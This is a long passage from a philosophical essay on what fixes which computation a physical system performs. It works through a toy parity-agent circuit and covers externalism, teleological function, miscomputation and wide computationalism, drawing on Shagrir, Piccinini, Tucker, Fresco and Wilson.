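He offers examples of this instead of a proof, and one of them fails. In that example, a gate is supposed to compute XOR at the higher cut and NAND at the lower one. NAND gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. Two inputs of 3 volts both count as 1 at the lower cut, so the output should be 0. But the gate outputs a middle voltage, which also counts as 1. So we can't pair just any two functions in this way, though the AND/OR device is enough to raise the problem.

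### The parity agent's other rules

Exchanging the labels 0 and 1 is a simpler way to get two functions from one gate. Harbecke and Shagrir (2019), in *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations*, take an example from the philosopher Mark Sprevak, a gate that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. It is an AND gate if 5 volts counts as 1 and an OR gate if 5 volts counts as 0. The same exchange turns the parity agent's XOR into XNOR, which outputs 1 if its two inputs are the same.

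| Old state | Percept line | New state | If high counts as 1 (XOR) | If high counts as 0 (XNOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| high | low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high | high | low | 1, 1 → 0 | 0, 0 → 1 |

With the labels exchanged, the coupled agent started in state 1, received 0, 0, 1, 0 and went through the states 0, 1, 1, 0. Its state is 1 exactly when it has received an even number of 0s. Only the percept labels determine whether the rule is XOR or XNOR. If we swap only the state labels, the rule is still XOR, because a percept of 1 still flips the state. Choosing between XOR and XNOR is therefore the same choice of hardware bridge that Bensinger's AI faced when it asked whether a positive voltage corresponded to its 1s or its 0s.

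A narrow theorist can reply that XOR and XNOR are the same pattern with different names. The circuit changes state on one signal and not on the other, and causal topology does not include the signals' names. The same is true of AND and OR. But this reply does not work for another gate that Harbecke and Shagrir describe. Its output is low if both inputs are low, high if exactly one input is high, and middle otherwise. It computes XOR at the 5-volt cut and OR at the 2.5-volt cut. Renaming cannot turn one into the other, because XOR gives 1 in two of the four rows of its truth table and OR gives 1 in three.

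Suppose we build the parity agent around this gate, with a capacitor that can hold any of the three voltages. The lamp is on, on, off, then on, and the state line starts low.

| Tick | Percept line | New state line | State, cut at 5 volts | State, cut at 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | high | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | high | middle | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | low | middle | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | high | high | 1 | 1 |

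At the higher cut, the circuit tracks whether the lamp has been on an odd number of times (the parity rule), and at the lower cut, it tracks whether the lamp has ever been on (the ever-lit rule). The circuit satisfies all four rows of each rule's truth table.

### From two functions to the surroundings

Shagrir's argument from cases like these has four steps.

1. One physical system can implement two different computations at the same time, through the same physical properties, and meet every condition on implementation for both.
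2. Nothing inside such a system favours one of the two computations over the other.
3. In a given setting, the system performs only one of them.
4. Therefore something besides the system's internal workings fixes which computation it performs.

The devices support the first two steps, so a narrow theorist who accepts the devices has to deny the third. Harbecke and Shagrir defend the third step by pointing to how people describe computing systems. We say that a cashier adds, and don't say that the cashier subtracts at the same time. The vision scientist David Marr noticed that several mathematical functions could find the edges in an image, and argued that the visual system computes a particular one of them.

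The motor might settle which rule is being computed. If it turns only above 5 volts, it turns at ticks 1 and 4, as the parity rule requires. A more sensitive motor that turns above 2.5 volts would turn at every tick, as the ever-lit rule requires. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds that the connections to input and output devices, such as sense receptors and muscle fibres, are enough to fix the computation, so we never need to look further out.

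Shagrir grants that a motor can settle what a system computes in a simple case, but suppose the motor turns slowly at middle voltages and fast at high ones. We would then have to decide whether slow turning counts as turning, so the original problem arises again for the motor's movement. He considers defining each output as one specific physical movement, but then a robot with metal arms could never run the same computation as a person.

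Harbecke and Shagrir make a similar point with an aircraft marshaller, who hears beeps in his headphones and raises one arm for a beep on one side and both arms for beeps on both sides. At a commercial airport, pilots move forward only when he raises both arms, so he computes AND. On an aircraft carrier, helicopter pilots lift off when he raises at least one arm, so he computes OR. The beeps and arm movements are the same in both places. If the example is right, the relevant surroundings include people who respond to the marshaller from a distance.

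### Two minds in one machine

Shagrir uses the devices against Chalmers's claim that the right causal structure is enough for a mind. If some very complex automaton is sufficient for a mind, a machine that implements it with three-voltage gates might also implement a second automaton of the same size. If that one is sufficient too, the machine has two minds.

When the gate that computes AND at either cut receives 3 volts on both inputs, it computes 0, 0 → 0 at one cut and 1, 1 → 1 at the other at the same time. A machine built from such gates could run two copies of the same automaton at once, each in a different state. One of its minds might then see a red ball while the other saw a blue one.

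Chalmers had already accepted that one piece of matter could have more than one mind, giving the example of a powerful future computer running two AI programs. Shagrir considers this consequence more damaging than Chalmers does. He argues that the additional minds would be deluded about the world and would have no effects of their own, and that a theory that allows them is a poor foundation for the science of the mind. Chalmers's example is also easier to accept, because two programs on one computer usually keep their data in different places, whereas Shagrir's two automata share every wire.

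The philosopher Matthias Scheutz suggested starting from the automaton that captures a system's entire causal structure, given a fixed way of sorting its physical states. For the AND/OR device, this is a gate with three values. But any system that implements the three-valued gate also implements AND and OR, so Scheutz's suggestion doesn't rule them out. We could insist that only the fullest automaton can give rise to a mind, but Shagrir objects that this is ad hoc, because a person would then have no mind if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

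### Three ways for surroundings to matter

These arguments lead to *computational externalism*, the thesis that two internally identical systems can compute different things because their surroundings differ. Its defenders disagree about what the surroundings contribute.

Shagrir (2022) argues in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. A computing system has to implement some formal structure, some of its physical quantities have to represent things, for example in the world around it, and the function it computes has to mirror a relation among those things. Marr's theory of vision illustrates the third condition. Light intensity tends to change sharply at the boundary of an object, and taking derivatives of the intensity picks out such changes. The early visual system does something equivalent to the retinal image, which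 is why its output corresponds to real edges. On this account, the three-voltage circuit computes the parity rule if its state represents whether the lamp has been on an odd number of times.

This removes the need to keep moving outward from the motor to whatever the motor affects. But many philosophers hoped to explain how a mind represents things by saying what it computes, and they cannot do so if the computation already depends on what its states represent. Shagrir accepts this consequence and sees little evidence that computation explains representation.

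Fresco (2021), in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation*, tries to use a system's surroundings to determine what it computes, without appealing to representation. On a short-arm account, a computation's inputs and outputs lie within the system, for instance at an animal's sense receptors. On Fresco's long-arm account, they can be things in the world, such as seeds. His main example is a brain circuit that receives one signal when an animal is hungry and another when it sees something that looks like food, and then sends a command to look for food. A hopping mouse probably gains energy on average only if it forages when both signals are present, so its circuit computes AND. A golden hamster hoards food in its cheek pouches and benefits from foraging when either signal is present, so its circuit computes OR. These ways of living shaped the circuit's role in each species over many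 generations.

Fresco admits he tailored the rodents to the argument, though he considers them biologically plausible. He is also only partly satisfied with his answer to Shagrir's three-level device. His example is a howler monkey that stays put, climbs partway up a tree or climbs to the top, depending on its hunger and on the leaves and fruit it sees. Fresco counts both kinds of climbing as movement, because a monkey lacks a reason to climb only if it isn't hungry and sees a bare tree. That makes the monkey's function OR. But the pattern also requires a monkey that isn't hungry to make a medium climb for plentiful fruit, which Fresco finds less plausible.

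Harbecke and Shagrir hold a third position, that the context helps determine which computation a system performs, but that a complete explanation of the computation need not describe the causal link between system and context. They think the marshaller would perform the same computation, through a very different mechanism, if he worked from the control tower, with colleagues whispering "beep" in his ears and buttons for raising a robot's arms. They also imagine a camera that sends a picture of a butterfly over the internet to a tablet in front of someone's eye, and they say the retina still computes the edges of the actual butterfly's wings.

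Suppose somebody had punched the fed agent's tape from the readings of the coupled agent's sensor. The signal would then come indirectly from the lamp, much as the picture comes from the butterfly. If Harbecke and Shagrir are right about the retina, the indirect route alone would not prevent the fed agent from computing something about the lamp. This tape differs from the original in where its holes came from, and nobody could see that by examining the circuit.

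### New colours without new wiring

These examples are mostly invented, and Richmond, in *Computational Externalism*, argues that a real example is better evidence for how scientists use the idea of computation. Human colour vision depends on three types of cone cell, which respond most to short, medium and long wavelengths of light. Circuits further along in the retina compare the cones' signals, for instance by subtracting medium-wavelength activity from long-wavelength activity. Our distant ancestors had only two types of cone and could distinguish fewer colours. Richmond claims that adding a third type changed the computation in the later circuits without any relevant change to their wiring.

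The best evidence comes from male squirrel monkeys, which have only two types of cone. In 2009, Mancuso and colleagues injected adult males with a virus carrying the gene for a third light-sensitive pigment. Once enough cones were producing the pigment, the monkeys could distinguish colours they previously could not. Most researchers think the change came too quickly for the early visual circuits to have rewired themselves. Jacobs and colleagues obtained a similar result in mice with an added pigment gene, but those mice had grown up with the extra cones, so their circuits had more time to adapt.

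Researchers have offered two accounts of what the circuits that process cone signals did before a third type of cone, sensitive to long wavelengths, was added. In the first, each cell compared the cone at the centre of a small patch with the cones around it to detect contrasts of brightness that help with seeing shapes. Once long-wavelength cones were scattered across the retina, the same wiring compared long wavelengths with medium ones. In the second, the circuits already compared medium with short wavelengths. After long-wavelength cones were added, some cells compared medium with short and long together, while others compared long with short and medium together. In both accounts, the same wiring came to perform a new computation.

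According to Richmond, an internalist will struggle to find something inside the animal that explains why the computation changed. Having another cone type isn't enough, because many women have four or five types and appear to perform the same colour computations as everyone else. An externalist can point out that the animal now uses differences in light that it previously couldn't.

This conclusion is weaker than it first appears, because the monkey's retina changed, so the case does not give us two internally identical animals that compute different things. Richmond acknowledges this and instead calls a view externalist if it must refer to the environment to explain why a system has its computational structure. We could draw the boundary around the later circuits, which stayed the same while the cones feeding them changed, but then the surroundings that matter are only a few cells away.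 A narrow theorist could also say that each circuit still subtracts the surround from the centre, and that "long minus medium" only describes what its inputs now carry. Richmond's best answer is that neuroscientists count this as a change in the computation itself. That is evidence about their practice, but it may not settle the matter for someone who asks a different question.

Richmond also uses a toy example that resembles the cut-off agent. A small network has a visible-light detector and an infrared detector, but its cornea blocks all infrared. The infrared detector has a working connection to the output, yet Richmond suggests it plays no part in what the network computes until a new cornea lets infrared through. By the same reasoning, a percept line that is always clamped would play no part in what the cut-off agent computes. Chalmers's first answer about the paralysed person supports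 the opposite conclusion, since he counts an input that never varies as part of the machine. Richmond does not argue for the claim about the toy network, and says that in a real case one would need to show what the computation was supposed to explain.

### One computation, or both

One narrow reply is that Shagrir's device performs a single computation, which can be described as either AND or OR. As Fresco explains, the philosopher Joe Dewhurst identifies a computation by the physical signals a device handles, the units that process them and the relations between its inputs and outputs. He treats labels such as "true" and "false" as later additions, so for him the device simply turns certain voltages into others.

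The difficulty is that no two devices are physically identical. Fresco points out that two AND gates in the same phone would perform different computations because their voltages differ slightly. A water-pressure gate could never perform the same computation as an electrical one. This would be a poor result for an agent looking for copies of itself, because a tiny difference in a capacitor would stop a duplicate circuit from running the agent's computation, whether or not anyone had plugged it in, and a simulated agent could never run it.

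Dimitri Coelho Mollo's version avoids this by grouping together all the signals that a device treats alike. A voltage gate and a water gate then perform the same computation if they have matching groups and respond to them in the same way. On this account, Shagrir's device performs one computation with three values, and AND and OR are descriptions added later. The cut-off agent performs the same computation as the coupled agent, because its circuit still sorts and transforms voltages in the same way. Fresco objects that scientists often explain what an animal does by naming a mathematical function, as when they say that a neuron in a locust multiplies to time the animal's escape from an approaching object. On Coelho Mollo's account, the multiplication is not part of what defines the neuron's computation.

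The other narrow reply is that the device performs AND and OR at the same time, contrary to the third step of Shagrir's argument. Harbecke and Shagrir object that this makes it pointless to call two systems computationally equivalent. A replica of someone's brain with one slightly different neuron could implement an extra automaton, and so would not perform exactly the same computations as the original. They also object that far too many things would compute, since a tap fed by two pipes would be an OR gate for water.

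The objection about equivalence is less serious if we compare systems with respect to one computation at a time. The brain and its replica can both run the automaton we care about even if the replica also runs another one. Chalmers already accepts that nearly everything implements some simple computation, so it isn't surprising that a tap does. The objection from practice is stronger, because people single out one function when they explain what a system does. But a narrow theorist can say that the setting explains why we are interested in that function, and that the system performs the others as well.

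If both functions count, a cut-off copy of the three-voltage circuit runs both the parity rule and the ever-lit rule, just as the coupled agent does. A circuit connected to the more sensitive motor also runs both, even though its motor follows the ever-lit rule and nothing there responds to the parity of its state. An agent that identifies itself with the parity rule would then have to accept that circuit as running its computation.

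### What chooses on the bench

If the surroundings determine which of the two rules a gate computes, a copy cut off from its surroundings may have lost what determined the rule. If we build each of the five versions around the three-voltage gate and give the coupled agent a motor that turns only above 5 volts, the table shows what is left to determine the rule in each version.

| Version | Does it satisfy either rule? | What in its present surroundings could choose? |
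|---|---|---|
| Coupled | both | the motor |
| Cut-off | both | nothing |
| Fed | both | nothing, since the tape's bits are the same at either cut |
| Replayed | neither, since the recording sets each voltage | no choice arises |
| Simulated | both, if the program works out each voltage | a simulated motor with the same threshold |

An externalist could say that the cut-off agent performs no definite computation. Harbecke and Shagrir say something similar about a retina transplanted into a heat detector. It may receive the same light and give off the same electrical signals and heat as before, but they think it no longer computes anything, because in the new device it only passes heat along. This answer is clear but severe when applied to a person, because someone who lost all sensation and movement would immediately stop performing any definite computation, even though their brain worked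 as before.

Counting past links would avoid this result. A circuit that drove the coupled agent's motor for years could keep the parity rule after somebody unplugged it. But a duplicate that came off the assembly line yesterday has no such past, so it and the unplugged original could be physically identical and still compute different things. Counting past links also raises the question of when a new setting starts to determine what a circuit computes. Fresco imagines swapping the foraging circuits of a mouse and a hamster. If evolutionary history alone fixes the function, the hamster now has an AND circuit, however it lives. Fresco prefers to also count what the animal learns afterwards, so that the circuit could take on a new function or end up computing neither AND nor OR.

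We could also ask which links the copy would have if somebody connected it, which seems a natural extension of the strong conditionals. But the copy would follow the parity rule with one motor and the ever-lit rule with another. If we specify the agent's own motor, we assume that the copy should be judged as a stand-in for the agent, which is part of what we wanted to find out. Richmond describes a view on which a system's computation depends on its current environment and every other environment it might occupy. Moving the system would then never change what it computes, so unplugging the agent would make no difference. But the three-voltage circuit could be connected to either motor, so this view would not determine which rule it computes unless we had a reason to exclude one of them.

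The last candidate is the copy's normal links, the connections that circuits of its kind usually have. An unplugged copy could still have these, and so could a new duplicate with no past of its own. But they depend on which kind the copy belongs to. A spare that a technician built from the agent's blueprint plausibly belongs with the agent, while one the same technician built from the same parts for a machine with the sensitive motor plausibly does not. The two circuits could be physically identical, so the difference would have to come from what the technician built each one to do.

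## Do a mechanism's purpose and setting decide what it computes?

In philosophy, a thing's teleological function is what it is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, so it is malfunctioning if it pumps badly but not if it beats quietly. The technician's two circuits could have different teleological functions even though they are physically identical. Piccinini makes teleological functions part of the definition of computing, so on his account, whether a circuit on a bench computes anything may depend on why it exists.

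### Piccinini's conditions

In *Physical Computation* (2015), Piccinini defines a computing system as a mechanism whose teleological function is to manipulate medium-independent vehicles according to a rule.

A mechanism has parts whose organised interaction explains what the whole does. This condition rules out little except things without parts and random collections. In *How to Explain Miscomputation*, Chris Tucker (2018) gives the example of his nose and his computer, which together are not a mechanism. The pair therefore does not compute, although the computer does.

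A mechanism's vehicles are the states it works on, such as voltages. They are medium-independent if they can be made of any material that can vary in the right ways. Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, recounts Piccinini's contrast between a mousetrap and a device that raises one number to the power of another. We can build a mousetrap from springs, a laser detector that drops a cage, or a hole under a cloth with cheese in the middle, but it always has to act on a mouse. The exponentiation device could work on anything that can take enough different values.

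A rule maps inputs, and any internal states, to outputs. *Review of Physical Computation* lists what each of Piccinini's conditions for computation excludes. Random-number generators follow no rule. Digestion, cooking and cleaning depend on particular materials. Planetary systems and the weather have no teleological function, because there is nothing they are supposed to do.

We can check most of these conditions for the parity agent by examining its circuit. The gate, the capacitor and the lines work together, water pressures could have replaced the voltages, and the XOR rule maps each percept and old state to a new state. But we can't tell from the circuit that it is *for* computing parity, because that depends on someone having wanted a motor that responds to a lamp in this way.

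### Goals and context

Piccinini's account involves the environment mainly through goals. In his 2020 definition, which Fuentes quotes, things of a certain type have a function if performing it is one of their causal roles and regularly contributes to a goal of organisms. A heart pumps blood, makes noise and produces the electrical signals that a cardiogram records, but only the pumping helps the animal survive. According to *Rethinking Biological Functions*, the contribution has to be regular and reliable, so a lucky side effect is not a function. For artefacts, the goals can be those of the designers or users, so a calculator's function depends on people outside the calculator.

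We also have to know how a mechanism connects to its environment to find out what it computes. A computer turns electricity into heat as reliably as it adds numbers, and we need to know about those connections to tell which of its properties matter. For a nervous system, Piccinini considers the connections only as far as the sense receptors and muscle fibres.

Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024) argue in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* that a mechanism's nearest functions sometimes don't settle what it computes. A robot arm run by a three-voltage circuit raises the same difficulty as Shagrir's slowly turning motor, because the voltages and movements don't show whether a partial rise should count as movement. Piccinini answers that a system usually performs its "maximal task", which uses all the differences among its inputs and outputs that matter to how it works,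 so the circuit would compute a three-valued function. Fresco and colleagues prefer to appeal to functions further from the mechanism when the nearer ones leave the question open, and they hold that nothing computes outside a functional context.

Context may help make a computation what it is, or it may only help us identify it. Miłkowski holds that we often cannot separate a mechanism from its context. In a comment on Tucker's earlier draft, *Miscomputing Individualistically*, he considers a gate like Sprevak's, which is AND or OR depending on which voltage we call 1. If the gate sits in a large chip, the surrounding gates may give us a reason to treat it as an OR gate. For example, a NOT gate and an OR gate together can compute "if p then q", and reading the circuit that way may make sense of the rest of the chip. He concludes that it may make little sense to draw a boundary around one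 part and ask what it computes by itself. He accepts that this leaves us with more hypotheses to search through.

Tucker's narrow reply is that the two labellings are one computation. He adds that looking at a mechanism's surroundings is only a way of learning what it does. We find out who is in a room by looking around it, but who they are doesn't depend on the room. But relabelling cannot turn the parity rule into the ever-lit rule, so for the three-voltage parity agent Tucker also needs an account of how a system's insides determine what it computes.

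### Piccinini without the purposes

Tucker's account is Piccinini's with two changes. He drops the requirement that a computing system have a teleological function, and he makes the account narrow. In his terms, what a system computes *supervenes* on its physical structure, so under the same laws of nature, two systems with the same physical structure compute the same thing.

Tucker also has to reject Piccinini's assumption that a part of a machine can treat two voltages as different digits only if the whole machine does. He imagines a part that distinguishes three voltage ranges and feeds a second part that distinguishes only voltages up to 5 volts from those above. The first part computes with three digits, but the combined device is an ordinary AND gate that uses two. He thinks the third digit disappears when we combine the parts.

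On this view, the three-voltage parity agent's gate computes a three-valued rule whichever motor we attach. The gate follows the parity rule only in combination with the less sensitive motor, and the ever-lit rule only in combination with the more sensitive one. A cut-off copy of the gate loses neither rule, because the gate alone never computed with two digits.

In his comments on the draft, Piccinini objects that Tucker hasn't explained how a system's insides determine which voltages belong together. There are indefinitely many ways to sort a device's physical states into 0s and 1s. Someone who knows the device's purpose can choose the sorting that fits it, but Tucker cannot use anything outside the device. Tucker answers that we should group voltages together when the differences between them don't affect the outputs. In a real gate, though, inputs of 1 volt and 2 volts may give slightly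 different outputs, and we would then have to decide whether that difference counts.

The parity agent partly avoids Piccinini's objection because its state feeds back into its own gate. If the gate pulls stray voltages back to a standard high or low, as digital circuits generally do, small differences disappear within a tick or two. The circuit itself then sorts its voltages into high and low, even on a bench. A single gate with nothing after it has no such loop, so the objection is stronger there.

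The main drawback of Tucker's account is that it may count solar systems as computing, since their parts interact and he can't exclude them for lacking a purpose. He considers this a small problem, because his account only adds systems whose internal structure would also make them eligible on Piccinini's. He thinks it is a worse mistake to say that a rock runs Minecraft, since the rock's structure prevents it from doing so in any environment. Piccinini, too, accepts that intentions alone can't make something compute. For readers still bothered by solar systems, Tucker sketches a compromise he calls quasi-individualism.

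### A parity agent with one faulty transition

Tucker's main argument for his view concerns miscomputation. A computer with a broken battery fails to do what it should, but it does not miscompute, because it isn't computing at all. A system miscomputes only if it computes something other than what it should. So a theory of miscomputation has to explain both what a faulty system computes and what it should be computing.

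The parity agent with the leaking capacitor is a simple test. It loses state 1 whenever it receives a 0. If it starts in state 0 and receives 1, 0, 1, 1, it behaves as follows.

| Tick | Percept | State required by the parity rule | State of the faulty agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

It seems natural to say the agent computes parity badly. It makes one mistake, at tick 2, and then applies the parity rule correctly to the wrong state. But we could also say it computes a different function perfectly, as Chalmers's strong conditionals imply.

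Tucker, too, requires a computation to describe what the system would do as well as what it does, so on his view the agent computes the different function. It is still miscomputing, because its builder meant it to follow the parity rule. Norms like this one come from outside the system, for instance from a designer's intentions or from evolution. Since what a system computes depends on its insides, while what it should compute depends on its surroundings, Tucker has a simple explanation of how the two can differ.

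His view has the odd consequence that, given the percepts 1, 1, 0, 1, the faulty agent computes the wrong function even though it gives all the right answers, since it never receives a 0 in state 1. Tucker makes a similar point with a device that turns 2 and 2 into 4, which might be adding or multiplying. Coelho Mollo's *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?* instead describes miscomputation as producing outputs that conflict with the function a system is supposed to compute. On that description, the agent miscomputes only when the leak changes an answer.

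According to Tucker, the view that purposes determine what a system computes has more trouble. He imagines three devices of the same kind, each of which should give an output of at most 5 volts for a certain input. One does, one gives 9 volts, and the third is too broken to give any output. If their shared purpose determined what they compute, all three would compute the same function.

Piccinini agrees that this would be absurd and says he never meant it. In his view, we use the device's purpose only to sort the voltages into 0s and 1s. We then look at which 0s and 1s the device produces to find the function it actually computes. For the leaking agent, this procedure gives the same result as Tucker's, so the leak isn't a reason to prefer either one.

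Tucker replies with a device whose output is stuck at 3 volts. It should turn the digits 0, 1 into 1, 1, 0, but it produces 0, 0, 0 whatever it receives. On Piccinini's procedure it computes the wrong answer, but Tucker thinks it computes nothing, because its inputs make no difference to its outputs. The replayed agent raises a similar problem. Suppose the coupled agent's state line broke and someone drove it from the recording while the lamp happened to go on, on, off, on. The bits would match the parity rule, so Piccinini's procedure would seem to count the agent as computing parity.

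Piccinini could add a requirement that a device's inputs affect its outputs, which his rule condition arguably implies already. Tucker expects such a repair and claims only that his theory does as well without the extra complication, so the argument is less decisive than it first seems. Although Tucker accounts for faulty devices more simply, Piccinini better explains why solar systems don't compute.

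Miscomputing also differs from having false beliefs about the world. *The Importance of Miscomputation*, a post on the Brains blog, points out that a system can compute correctly with wrong representations. Likewise, the fed agent's arithmetic is correct even though the agent has no lamp to report on.

The leak also complicates the search for copies. Suppose the coupled agent itself has the leak and doesn't know it. A sound spare then runs the rule the agent is supposed to follow, while a spare with the same leak runs the rule it actually follows. An agent asking which circuits run "its" computation has to choose between the two. To predict its next state it would need the leaky spare, but its description of itself as a parity agent would lead it to the sound one.

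### Can anything have the purpose of computing?

Coelho Mollo raises a different problem for Piccinini than Tucker does. A thing gets its teleological function, or purpose, from what it does or from what earlier things of its type did. But what a thing can do depends on its material. The parity agent turns a motor because its output is a voltage, and the same pattern in water pressure would not turn that motor. If purposes depend on materials and computing does not, it's hard to see how anything could have the purpose of computing.

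He considers giving up one side of the conflict. We could say that a system's purpose is just to turn certain physical quantities into others by a rule, but then cell membranes and thermometers would count as computing. We could tie the purpose to a particular quantity, such as voltage, but that would bring back Dewhurst's problem with the water-pressure gate. Dropping purposes altogether would make it hard to say why a computer's adding matters more than its giving off heat, and would remove the difference between correct and incorrect computing.

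Coelho Mollo's own solution is that some purposes concern patterns instead of materials. Engineers often start from a plan that specifies logic gates, memory and their connections, and then choose materials that can carry it out. They want the machine to have that pattern. For minds, he relies on functionalism, the view that causal topology makes something a mind. If we replaced someone's neurons with parts that interacted in the same way, the new parts would help the person survive just as the neurons had, apart from differences such as speed and size. Digestion is different, because anything that digests has to break up food. His solution is therefore only as secure as functionalism, and he accepts that dependence as reasonable.

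The replacement parts in this argument must also connect properly to the senses and muscles, or they would not help anyone survive. So even a purpose defined without reference to materials depends on connections that a cut-off copy lacks.

Coelho Mollo also holds that a system's functional organisation, including its purpose, determines which computation it performs, and that the mechanism explains only how. For the parity agent, the functional description is that a 1 flips the state, a 0 leaves it alone, and doing this is the system's purpose. The mechanistic description includes the capacitor and its charge. When the agent leaks, we can identify which transition has gone wrong from the functional description, but we need the mechanistic one to explain why.

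### Three identical circuits

We can test how much purpose matters by comparing three cut-off agents with the same wiring and the same charge. One ran the lamp and motor for years until somebody unplugged it. Another was built from the same blueprint last week and has never been plugged in. The last formed by accident, when scrap metal melted and cooled into exactly this arrangement. This is extremely unlikely, but physically it is a much smaller coincidence than a Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms by chance out of disordered matter.

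The verdicts depend partly on where purposes come from. Coelho Mollo distinguishes two main theories. On a goal-based theory, such as Piccinini's, a thing's function depends on how things of its type contribute to goals. On a selected-effects theory, it depends on which effects of earlier things of its type explain why the type still exists. On this theory, hearts are for pumping because animals whose hearts pumped survived and had offspring.

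| View | Unplugged after years | Built and never plugged in | Formed by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker | computes parity | computes parity | computes parity |
| Tucker, if the circuit leaks | miscomputes | miscomputes | computes another rule, with no error |
| Piccinini's goal-based view | has the function of computing parity | has it, because its builder meant it to | has no function until someone uses it |
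| Selected effects | has the function | has it, if it comes from a design that people kept because it worked | has no function |

On Tucker's view, the three circuits perform the same computation but don't have the same norms. If all three had the leak, the veteran and the new circuit would be broken, but the accidental one would not, because nobody meant it to do anything.

The goal-based and selected-effects theories usually agree about the veteran, but they can disagree if it is out of date. Suppose its owner has replaced every parity agent with a newer model, and the last one is in a drawer. Circuits of its type no longer contribute to anyone's goals, so on a goal-based theory it may have lost its function. On a selected-effects theory, it could keep that function because of its past.

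If the new circuit is a prototype, it is a problem for selected-effects accounts of function, because there were no earlier circuits of its type whose effects could have been selected. Coelho Mollo allows for this by counting a designer's choice among alternative designs as a kind of selection. In *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo also argues that functions based on intentions can be objective, because what a designer intended is a fact about the world. An agent could therefore find out that a copy's function is to compute parity, but it would have to investigate the technician as well as the circuit.

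The accidental circuit is the hardest case for an account that includes purposes. Its percept line would flip its state exactly as the veteran's would, but on Piccinini's account it doesn't compute. If someone found it, wired it to a lamp and a motor, and began using it that way, it would start computing, even though its internal wiring had not changed. Tucker finds it mildly counterintuitive that two physical duplicates undergoing the same processes could differ in whether they compute. He compares the worry to the one about swampman, the philosopher Donald Davidson's imaginary duplicate of a person, formed by chance when lightning strikes a swamp.

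A goal-based theory may handle swampman better than the accidental circuit. Swampman has no past, but its heart and brain help keep its body alive from the start, whereas the circuit on the bench has no body and no user. On a selected-effects theory, swampman's brain has no function at first, so it does not compute if computing requires a function.

A mechanism can also have a function without performing it. Fresco and colleagues describe the heart's functions as a series that runs outward, from expanding and contracting to pumping blood and then to supplying the body with oxygen. A heart that a machine keeps beating outside the body still contracts, but it supplies no organs. Similarly, the unplugged veteran still performs its function, on a run of 0s, if that function is to flip its state for each high voltage and keep it for each low one, but if its function is to make a motor respond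 to a lamp, it stopped performing it when somebody pulled the plug. Tucker quotes Piccinini as writing that a mechanism's states are not digits while it isn't performing its function. Read strictly, this would mean that the veteran computes nothing on the bench if its function involves the lamp.

Miłkowski's comment doesn't deal with unplugged mechanisms, and it is unclear what he would say about these three circuits. If context means a circuit's present surroundings, all three have the same bench and clamp, which don't help to identify a computation. If context includes the setting a circuit came from or was built for, only the veteran and the new circuit have such a setting.

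An agent that wanted only to predict what these circuits will do could ignore all these differences, because the circuits would go through the same states if they were connected to the same lamp. Their purposes would matter if the agent wanted to know whether a circuit was working properly, or if it had already decided that only things with the right function could be itself. In the second case, it would also have to ask about its own origins. Nothing in the percept stream 1, 1, 0, 1 shows whether anyone designed the circuit that receives it, so an agent that could not rule out an accidental origin would have to doubt whether it was computing.

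## Can part of an agent's computation lie outside the agent?

Things outside a circuit, such as a motor, a lamp or a technician's intentions, might help determine which rule it computes even if the whole computation takes place inside it. Some philosophers go further and claim that steps of the computation can take place in the surroundings. If they are right, removing an agent intact from its surroundings may leave part of its computation behind.

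### The premise that Wilson denies

The claim began as a reply to individualism in psychology, the view that a person's psychological states depend only on that person's intrinsic physical properties. Many philosophers thought individualism followed from the idea that the mind is a kind of computer. *Wide Computationalism* (Wilson, 1994) sets out their reasoning in three steps.

1. Psychology classifies mental states and processes only as computational states and processes.
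2. An individual's computational states and processes depend only on that individual's intrinsic physical states.
3. Therefore, psychology classifies only states and processes that depend on nothing but the individual's intrinsic physical states.

Wilson does not dispute the first premise but denies the second, because it assumes that a computing system always lies inside an individual. A formal system consists of symbols and rules, and this definition does not specify where the things that serve as symbols must be. For example, someone working through a long proof at a blackboard may keep in their head only pointers to symbols on the board.

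In his view, the person keeps the usual boundary, which excludes the blackboard, and is one part of a larger computing system. Part of an agent's computation can therefore lie outside the agent without the agent expanding to include it.

Individualists have defended the second premise in two ways. Gabriel Segal treats it as a factual claim. He accepts that a computing system could in principle be larger than a person, but thinks a person and their environment are never integrated enough to form one. In a 1992 article, Frances Egan derived the premise from the nature of computation. She argued that two systems that are the same molecule for molecule perform the same operations on the same symbols, so what they compute cannot depend on their surroundings. Wilson answers that this holds for duplicate systems, but applies to duplicate people only if we already assume that the system and the person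 are the same thing.

### Programs in the environment

On Wilson's account, to find a wide computational system we need to formally describe both something in the environment and the organism's internal states, and find causal transitions from one to the other that amount to steps in a computation. The system implements a program if its physical transitions match the program's, whether or not some of the physical states are outside the organism.

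Many programs will match any given device in this way. Wilson says we know which program an ordinary computer is running because we know which disk someone inserted. Similarly, he says, a wide system implements the "program" stored in the part of the environment with which the organism interacts. He keeps the quotation marks because researchers have to discover which symbols describe the environment, and the result may be too simple to count as a program. One weakness of the comparison is that a computer can keep running a program from memory after someone removes the disk, so a store of instructions need not be part of the system that follows them.

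Wilson takes his main examples from perception and animal navigation. According to one theory of vision, separate groups of neurons respond to different striped patterns, and any natural scene can be broken down into such patterns. Each pattern is defined by the spacing, contrast, direction and starting point of its stripes. Psychologists who use this theory analyse scenes mathematically as well as studying eyes and brains. They plot how contrast in the world becomes contrast in what a person sees, as an engineer would for a lens. Wilson concludes that the formal system they study begins in the scene.

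His other example is how ants and bees keep track of their position. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel argues that they use their speed, their heading relative to the sun, and a representation of the sun's compass direction to calculate their distance and direction from the nest. They get that representation from a sighting of the sun and an internal clock.

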